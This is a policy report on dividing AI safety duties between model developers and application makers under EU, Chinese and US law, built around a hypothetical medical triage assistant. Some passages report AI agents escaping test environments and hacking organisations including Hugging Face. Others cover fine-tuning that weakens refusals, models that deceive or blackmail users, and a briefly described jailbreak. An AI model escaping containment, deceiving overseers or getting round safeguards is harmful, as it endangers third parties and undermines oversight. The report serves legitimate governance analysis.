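### The integrator modifies the model

Integrators can change a model in many ways. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank these changes from light to heavy and consider which should make the integrator the model's "provider", the AI Act's term for the company legally responsible for it.

| Modification | What it alters | Does the integrator become the model's provider? |
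|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The text that guides the model's answers | Usually not, unless the instructions call for harmful output |
| Settings such as "temperature" | How random the answers are | Usually not |
| Retrieval | The documents the model consults before answering | Usually not, unless they could contribute to a catastrophe |
| Custom chatbot | Instructions and documents together | Usually not, but it might if the chatbot poses as a doctor without safeguards |
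| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Depends on the computing power used and the likely consequences |
| Distillation | A smaller model learns to imitate a larger one | Yes, because the result is a new model |

Every change above fine-tuning leaves the weights alone, so the developer's test results still hold for the model as tested, but they may not reflect what it can do in its new setting. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues (2023) on cheap ways to improve a finished model, including giving it tools and better prompts. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. An integrator could therefore invalidate an inability argument without changing the weights if the developer had tested the model without tools and left no margin for such gains.

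After fine-tuning, even the tests of the model's refusals need repeating. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several models on harmless, commonly used datasets. This could unintentionally weaken the safety training of both published models and models that customers could fine-tune only through the developer's service.

The company behind the triage assistant could easily make the same mistake. It might fine-tune the model on thousands of well-written medical conversations and find that the model ranks messages better. The model might also have become more likely to help with a cyberattack, but the company would not discover this because none of its tests would include such a request.

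### The one-third threshold

The European Commission considers an integrator to be the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

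For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words in the training text. Take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. A hospital software company then fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens of medical text.

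Original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Threshold: one third of that = 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

Fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The fine-tuning is 50,000 times too small to make the company a provider. The company would have to train the model on more than five trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. An integrator that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. In this example, the fixed threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²², roughly a sixtieth of the real one, so the developer's secrecy would make the rule stricter for its customer. The fine-tuning would still be about 800 times too small to reach the fixed threshold.

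A company that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

The threshold is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies from duties they could not carry out. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and says it is mainly meant for the future. But Qi and colleagues' result shows that a small modification can weaken safeguards, and giving a model new instructions or documents requires no training.

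In response to a draft of the guidelines, Hacker and Holweg proposed keeping the threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured check for what could go wrong. An integrator that failed either test would become the provider. Connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's archive would probably raise concern, for example, but connecting it to an ordinary company archive would not. If a maintenance assistant consults outdated manuals, the fault lies in the choice of documents, so they would normally leave the case to liability law and the rules for applications.

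Consequence scanning would catch many cheap but dangerous changes. It works less well for accidental damage, because someone reviewing harmless medical conversations has little reason to expect trouble. Hacker and Holweg say that well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns. They considered requiring thorough tests after every fine-tuning, which would deal with this problem, but thought the burden too heavy for many companies.

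Williams and colleagues would start by having the developer anticipate likely modifications, leave a margin for them in its safety case, and restrict or monitor fine-tuning where it can. Much of this is impractical once the weights are public. They suggest that duties might later extend to integrators who knowingly weaken a regulated model's safeguards or have other reasons to think they have created an unacceptable risk. An integrator who weakened the safeguards by accident might not meet either condition.

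A cheaper remedy would be for the developer to supply a standard set of safeguard tests, which the integrator runs after each fine-tuning. The integrator could then detect weakened safeguards without needing to understand why they had weakened. Williams and colleagues propose something similar as voluntary guidance. Hacker and Holweg also recommend keeping a copy of the original model, so that investigators can check whether a fault predated the modification.

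### The user finds a new use

Putting an unchanged model to a new use doesn't make the developer's tests of the model any less valid, but it may make the evidence about the application useless. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys software that a vendor had assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to choose which employees to promote, based on attendance records and performance reviews. Nobody has tested whether the software can judge a promotion from that information.

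A general chatbot has not been assessed for a specific purpose, so there is no approved purpose to compare a new use against. Under the AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk also becomes the provider of that high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg think this happens as soon as a personnel department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if people check the results. Schnurr thinks it is less clear whether the purpose has changed when staff rank the candidates themselves and use a chatbot to summarise or compare their CVs. He argues that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. It is even harder to say who changed the purpose when an AI agent with access to a company's files starts sorting applications without being told to.

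These companies could not produce most of the evidence a provider needs, so in practice a strict reading would mainly ban casual use. A ban may be reasonable for hiring, but it would work only if employers knew about the rule and noticed when staff broke it.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices agree on some changes before they make them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version of guidance that it first finalised in December 2024. As Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises it, a plan has three parts:

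1. the changes the maker intends to make
2. the method for developing, testing and introducing them
3. an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, although some other changes still need one.

The maker of an eye-screening product, for instance, might plan to support a second camera. The plan could specify the camera, the number of patients in the test and the share of diseased eyes that the software must detect. The maker could release the update if the software passed; otherwise, patients would stay on the old version. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the provider of a high-risk system sets out in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

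All this is much easier when the maker trains its own model. A company that rents a model cannot describe an update the model's developer has not announced. It may also be unable to test the update before patients receive it, or to refuse it if the test goes badly.

A contract could solve the last two problems. The developer would promise to keep each version unchanged, give several months' notice before retiring it, and let the integrator test the replacement in the meantime. The promise would also have to cover the developer's filters and hidden instructions, since changing those can alter the answers as much as a new model can.

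Describing the change is harder. "Replace the model with any later version that passes our tests" would put the whole burden on the tests, and tests sometimes pass a bad model by luck. A model that misses 1% of emergencies has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test cases without a mistake. If the developer released twelve such versions and the integrator tested each on 300 new cases, the chance that at least one would pass is

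1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The integrator could test each version on more cases or accept fewer updates. A regulator could also limit the plan to small revisions of one model and require the integrator to apply again for a new generation. Plans with such limits could work for a triage assistant that gives one of three fixed answers, but they would be much less convincing for a product that answers free-form medical questions.

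If the integrator ran published weights on its own computers, it would fully control updates but would also have to find and install fixes itself. In aviation, when the FAA requires a design change to correct an unsafe condition, the certificate holder must submit one for approval and then make the details available to every operator. An AI developer that discovers a serious flaw may have to withdraw a version the same day, before integrators can finish testing its replacement. The triage assistant's plan would therefore need a fallback that uses no model, such as sending every message straight to a nurse.

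## How do the EU and China divide duties between model and application makers?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It banned a few practices, set requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most other software unregulated. A company that sold a hiring tool would have been responsible for the whole product, including any model inside it. The final Act has separate duties for model developers and for the makers of high-risk applications. China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public, with a separate local procedure for products that call a model already on file with the regulator.

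### How models entered the AI Act

National governments in the Council of the EU changed the draft first. In December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, they agreed that general-purpose systems which might be used for high-risk purposes should meet some of the high-risk requirements, with the details to follow. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, proposing that model developers should have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and document each model before releasing it.

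The European Parliament wanted to share responsibility more fairly along the supply chain. Under the 2021 draft of the AI Act, a start-up that rented a model would have had duties that only the model's developer could fulfil.

France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for models in November 2023, when the negotiations were almost over. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, so such rules would contradict the Act's approach. They also feared that untested requirements would hold back European developers while France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with American companies. They proposed codes of conduct instead, under which developers would publish a standard description of each model and face no penalties at first.

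The first objection is close to the argument that Narayanan and Kapoor made a few months later. The second is about industrial policy and would be a reason for light rules on models even if the first were wrong.

EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have documentation duties, and developers of the most capable models would also have to assess and reduce severe risks. Parliament got these duties written into binding law, while France, Germany and Italy got a threshold for the heavier duties that almost no model had crossed at the time. Developers could also use codes, which the three governments had favored, to show that they comply. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

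### What model developers owe

The duties on all developers have applied since 2 August 2025. Nemko, a testing company, lists them as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

The documentation comes in two versions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, can request the first. The second is for integrators and must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents: the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data.

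This is much less than an aircraft maker gets from an engine's manual. The triage assistant's maker would learn how long a patient's message can be, but the annex does not mention error rates or the conditions under which a safety claim holds. Developers of the most capable models have to document their evaluation results, but in the version for the AI Office rather than the one for application makers. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare either version unless the model has systemic risk.

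The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 70-billion-parameter model in the fine-tuning example took 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is just below the threshold, but training it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would have exceeded it. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Fortune (2026) quotes the Commission's examples of systemic risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

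Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the computers it runs on. Most of these developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to do this, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signatories write a safety framework and report to the AI Office on each model they release.

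None of this is certification, because no independent body has to find that a model meets the requirements before its developer can sell it in the EU. The code does not provide certification either. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states in its preamble that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", the legal benefit a company gets from following an official European standard. An integrator therefore cannot treat a developer's signature on the code as proof that the model complies.

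### What application makers must prove

An application can be high-risk under the EU AI Act for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, exams and some police work. Either way, its maker must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, give users proper instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and security.

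The product then has to undergo a conformity assessment. For most uses on the list, including hiring, the maker assesses its own product, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. ISO and IEC call this a supplier's declaration of conformity. An independent assessment, which would count as certification, is compulsory only for some biometric systems and for products where product law already requires one.

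| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Is it certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models, with some open-source exemptions | 2 August 2025 | No |
| Evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting incidents, security | Developers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No |
| Self-assessment and declaration | Makers of applications for most listed uses | 2 December 2027 | No |
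| Assessment by a notified body | Makers of some biometric systems | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Assessment by a notified body | Makers of medical devices and other products, where product law requires it | 2 August 2028 for the AI requirements | Yes |

The last three dates are new. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards that would explain how to comply, the national authorities and the assessment bodies were all late. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. The delay does not affect the duties on models, which negotiators added late. So for at least sixteen months the EU can enforce those duties while the high-risk rules, the core of the 2021 draft, are on hold.

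The high-risk rules will not cover a system that is already on the market when they start, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could launch a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 and stay outside the rules for as long as it does not change the design significantly. The European Parliament and Council did not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, some makers will have a reason to keep using an old model after a safer one is available.

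The delay also affects what integrators can demand from suppliers. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. This agreement is the closest thing in the Act to an engine's installation manual, and since the 2026 amendment a supplier that breaks the rule can be fined. But Article 25 is in the part of the Act that legislators postponed. Until it applies, an integrator is entitled only to the standard documentation.

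Article 25's exemption for suppliers of free and open-source components does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models, so a developer that publishes its model's weights still has to provide an agreement. For the thousands of strangers who download the files, it could probably do so only through general licence terms that don't address any particular product.

Notified bodies that already certify medical devices can assess compliance with the AI requirements for now, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They will have to specify which technologies they can assess, and the European Parliament and Council created separate codes for generative AI and for agents. A body competent to examine an eye screener will not automatically be competent to examine a triage assistant built on a language model.

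### When is a general chatbot high-risk?

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose. The Act determines that purpose from the provider's own documents, as EU medical device law does. A general chatbot has no specific intended purpose, but people can use it to screen job applicants. In 2026, lawyers were still arguing about when a chatbot's use makes it high-risk.

The Act supports more than one answer. Under the definition alone, a developer that never mentions hiring has not made a hiring system. But the Act's preamble says that general-purpose systems may be used as high-risk systems by themselves, and another article sets out how national authorities should handle a general-purpose system that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg focus on when the user becomes responsible, as does Schnurr, but they disagree about how little a user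 has to do to become responsible.

If responsibility moves to the user, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave an employer with all of a provider's duties but without the information needed to fulfil them.

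The same regulation takes a different approach to fake intimate images. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale in the EU of systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, even if the provider never intended this. The ban applies if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards, which can include refusal training, filters and monitoring for abuse. The ban is close to the rule Wang and colleagues suggested for image generators, and it covers the whole deployed service.

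Legislators could apply the same test to high-risk uses. A company would then be responsible for its chatbot's use in hiring or medical triage if it could foresee that use, whatever its terms said. This would close the loophole, but almost every high-risk use of a general chatbot is foreseeable, so the developer would have to meet the requirements for all of them or block them. Users lose little when a chatbot refuses to make fake nudes, but they would lose a lot if it refused to discuss CVs or chest pain.

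### The Commission's powers over models

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model developers since 2 August 2026. It says its AI Office can request information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

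The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with developers since 2025. It is unclear whether the office has the capacity for anything more adversarial. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

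The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising applications, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model, apart from exceptions that include medical devices, critical infrastructure and the courts. A single authority can therefore examine both the chatbot and its underlying model. When one company supplies the model and another builds the application, the AI Office usually supervises the model and a national authority supervises the application, so supervision is split in the cases where evidence is most likely to get lost.

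### Does the research exemption cover the break-ins?

The first test of these powers concerns the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission gained its powers only days after the Hugging Face break-in became public, as Tech Policy Press pointed out. Both companies are American, but the amended Act (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, 2026) covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

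Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests to advanced developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

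On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Nobody has yet found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

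The companies' best defence may be Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. It makes sense for a university group, which should not need to comply with product law to train an experimental model, but is less suitable for a company running more than a thousand agents that can attack other people's computers.

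Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this reading some support, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's view that a model has a single lifecycle also supports it. A defence lawyer would reply that these duties apply to model providers, and that a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market.

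The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks into a real company is literally operating in the real world, but the definition fits badly because the companies running the tests meant them to stay inside a simulation.

The outcome may therefore depend on which models were already on sale in the EU when the tests took place. The Commission's case looks strongest for those models and weakest for OpenAI's unreleased research model. If the exemption protects unreleased research models, the EU's rules for models will miss them, just as reviews of applications do.

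### Filing and registration in China

China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services for the public, including those that a company offers to other developers through a programming interface. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, a provider must go through one of two official procedures if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company that offers its own model files the service with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company whose product directly calls a model already on file registers the product with the regulator's local office.

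The second route has become popular. The latest figures come from a 20 November notice by the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and the earlier ones from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| | Filed nationally | Registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| Added during 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
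| Added in September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total on 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, filings rose by two thirds and registrations more than doubled.

The notice does not specify what officials check at either step. The fullest public account of the filing checks is TC260-003, a technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024 and a national standard has since built on. It requires the company to check samples of its training data and test the model's answers. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

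Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. One group covers inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields, including medical information. A pass mark of 90% allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. The questions also cover so many subjects that a pass would be very weak evidence that a model can recognise a heart attack.

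Registration appears to be lighter. Local offices set their own requirements, but they typically ask which filed model the product calls and how the company will block forbidden content. The notice reserves this route for products that call a filed model directly, which suggests a company that retrains the model would need its own filing.

In Chinese administrative law, a filing is nominally a record, not a permission. In practice, companies have had to wait for the regulator to complete it before launching a service, so it works much like a licence. For the integrator, the filing also resembles a component certificate, though it rests mainly on evidence about content.

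Suppliers also have duties under an older set of rules. Providers of services that synthesise text, images or voices must file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The companies that supply the technology behind those services must do the same, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

Unlike the EU, China also requires generative AI products to display the name and filing or registration number of the service they use, either in a prominent place or on the product page. These labels could help people identify products that share a model's flaw.

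However, the filings may not keep up with the models. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that only one service changed its filing information in September and October. Developers presumably updated far more of the roughly 1,200 filed services in those two months, so most updates evidently do not lead to an amended filing.

### The triage assistant under both systems

Suppose a Dutch company builds the triage assistant on a rented model. The model's developer must already give the company the standard documentation. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also have evaluated it for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but neither duty produces evidence about how well the model performs triage.

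The assistant is probably a medical device, because its stated purpose is to sort patients by urgency. In that case a notified body must examine it before it goes on sale, and the AI Act will classify it as high-risk. It may also be high-risk under Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage. The European Parliament and Council have decided that in such cases the company follows the procedure for medical devices, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it. They did not expressly decide which starting date applies, though a literal reading favours the earlier one, 2 December 2027. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already protects patients equally well, so that makers can skip the matching AI requirements.

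A Chinese company would start by choosing a model already filed with the regulator. If its assistant replies to patients, the company would probably have to register the product with the regulator's local office. If only nurses see the ranking, it might not have to register, because the 2023 rules exclude services that a company does not offer to the public.

Medical device law might not apply either. 2021 guidance from China's medical products regulator treats AI software as a device when it analyses data from medical devices, such as scans. The guidance does not cover software that works on patients' own descriptions of their complaints, which are all that the triage assistant reads.

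| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| What the model's developer must do | Document the model, and evaluate it if it has systemic risk | File it, if it offers the model as a public service |
| What the integrator can rely on | The documentation and, once the high-risk rules start, a written agreement | The developer's filing |
| Who examines the triage assistant | A notified body | A local office of the internet regulator, if the assistant serves the public |
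| What the examination is mainly about | Safety and performance for the stated purpose | Content, and which filed model the product uses |

The Dutch company has the harder job, because it must prove, with little help from the developer's documents, that the assistant is safe for patients. The Chinese company can reach the market sooner, but its registration would not show that the assistant puts heart attack patients at the top of the queue. Both companies would have to measure how often the assistant misses an emergency, but only the Dutch company could count on an assessor asking for the result.

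## Does United States policy target models, uses or companies?

The United States has no national law like the EU's AI Act. AI companies there face a few state laws, an unpublished federal framework, and ordinary laws on matters such as fraud, hacking and defective products. Since 2024, politicians have argued over whether new rules should apply to models, their uses, or the companies that develop them.

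### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, targeted models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and write safety plans for them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have needed to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled.

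Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a model's cost and size are poor guides to its danger. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system is "deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

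People who favor certifying applications make the same complaint about deployment. SB 1047 would have covered a large model that wrote bedtime stories but not a small one that sorted emergency patients. But the bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, and someone may be able to use the story app to get the large model's help with a cyberattack.

The objection about size has held up better. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released its o1 models, which work through a problem before answering and do better when given more time. The smallest, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it could beat many leading models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that nobody has settled how to count training compute. For example, a regulator would have to decide whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a failed training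 run that the developer had to repeat.

A law could instead use dangerous abilities to determine which developers it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a developer would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, because finding one would bring the developer under the law.

### What the states require now

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserves the heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. These large developers must:

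- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments
- send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house

Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish a shorter report. All developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

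Developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that promises little has little to comply with. AEI still considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so July's break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but that part excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it.

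New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027.

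Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires developers of the most advanced models to be transparent, have safety frameworks and report incidents.

The makers of the triage assistant and the story app have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act unless they also train very large models. They can read what the developer publishes, but neither law entitles them to the evidence they would need to make their own safety case.

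### The case for regulating only use

Many people in the technology industry would prefer no special rules for models. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, compares a model to a hammer. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not tell manufacturers how to make hammers. The firm argues that rules for developers would burden start-ups without changing whether a criminal is liable for fraud.

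The hammer comparison leaves out tools such as cars and aircraft, whose manufacturers must follow design rules. It also assumes that a person is using the tool, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and the main federal hacking law punishes people who access a computer intentionally. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can seldom detect dangerous tendencies that a model acquired in training. A rule about how people use a model would not help them if the model might deceive or blackmail them.

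The IEEE Spectrum article *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* argues for use-based rules partly on grounds of copying and free speech. Once someone has published a model's weights, other people can copy them at almost no cost and run them in countries where US law doesn't apply, so a licensing requirement would restrict only the companies that comply with it.

The ease of copying published weights is a good reason to doubt rules that start after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Rules on use are just as hard to enforce on private copies, so the copying argument counts against them too. The leading American developers have mostly kept their weights private, so the argument applies to their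 models only if someone steals or leaks the weights.

The free-speech argument starts from court decisions that treat computer source code as speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. If weights are speech too, a law that requires permission to publish them might be an unconstitutional prior restraint. According to Lawfare, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a public comment warning the government that export controls on published weights could raise this problem.

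Programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for machines to run, but nobody can read a file of billions of model weights. US courts have not settled whether this difference puts weights outside the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer. Based on the Supreme Court's rulings on film censorship, these might be a short deadline for the licensing decision, a prompt court hearing and a requirement that the government prove its case. Even with these protections, the federal government may struggle to regulate models with published weights. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of rulings has left it little room to do so.

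The argument is weaker for models that companies only rent out. A rule requiring a company to test such a model before selling access would regulate a commercial service and would not stop anyone from publishing anything.

Rules on use can also be surprisingly burdensome. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* endorses the view that they often end up with a much broader scope, though they may sound friendlier to business. For example, Texas's HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and many business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, healthcare or other important services.

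The bill's definition of a decision included small steps towards the final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, so the company might have needed an impact assessment just to post it. A law limited to the final hiring decision would avoid the most extreme cases like this, but it would still cover far more companies than a law for the handful that train the most advanced models.

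### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), targets models by what they can do. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies. This approach doesn't rely on training compute, and it would give developers less opportunity to avoid the rules by not looking for dangerous abilities. But the test covers only hacking, so the order could miss a model whose main danger was its knowledge of biology.

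Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, reports that the window had shrunk from 90 days and that officials added a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could miss important models if big developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

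Ten days later, the government showed that it could also stop a release through export controls. It sent Anthropic a directive barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said the technique had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It argued that banning every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in making this case, and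 outsiders could not compare its account with the government's evidence.

The government eased the controls in late June, letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted them on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026), the Commerce Department said that exporting the models no longer required a licence. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test future models before release. Anthropic also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

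The dispute was about a deployed service, because a jailbreak matters only if there are safeguards to get around. But the directive stopped every application built on the two models. If the story app had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working that Friday evening along with the security tools. Aviation authorities also ground every aircraft with a suspect engine, but they publish the reason and what operators must do before flying again.

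### Is this licensing?

OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress argues that these events turned the voluntary framework into licensing, because any developer that refused to take part could now expect to be treated like Anthropic. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that one administration decides, in secret and without explicit authority from Congress, which models the public can use.

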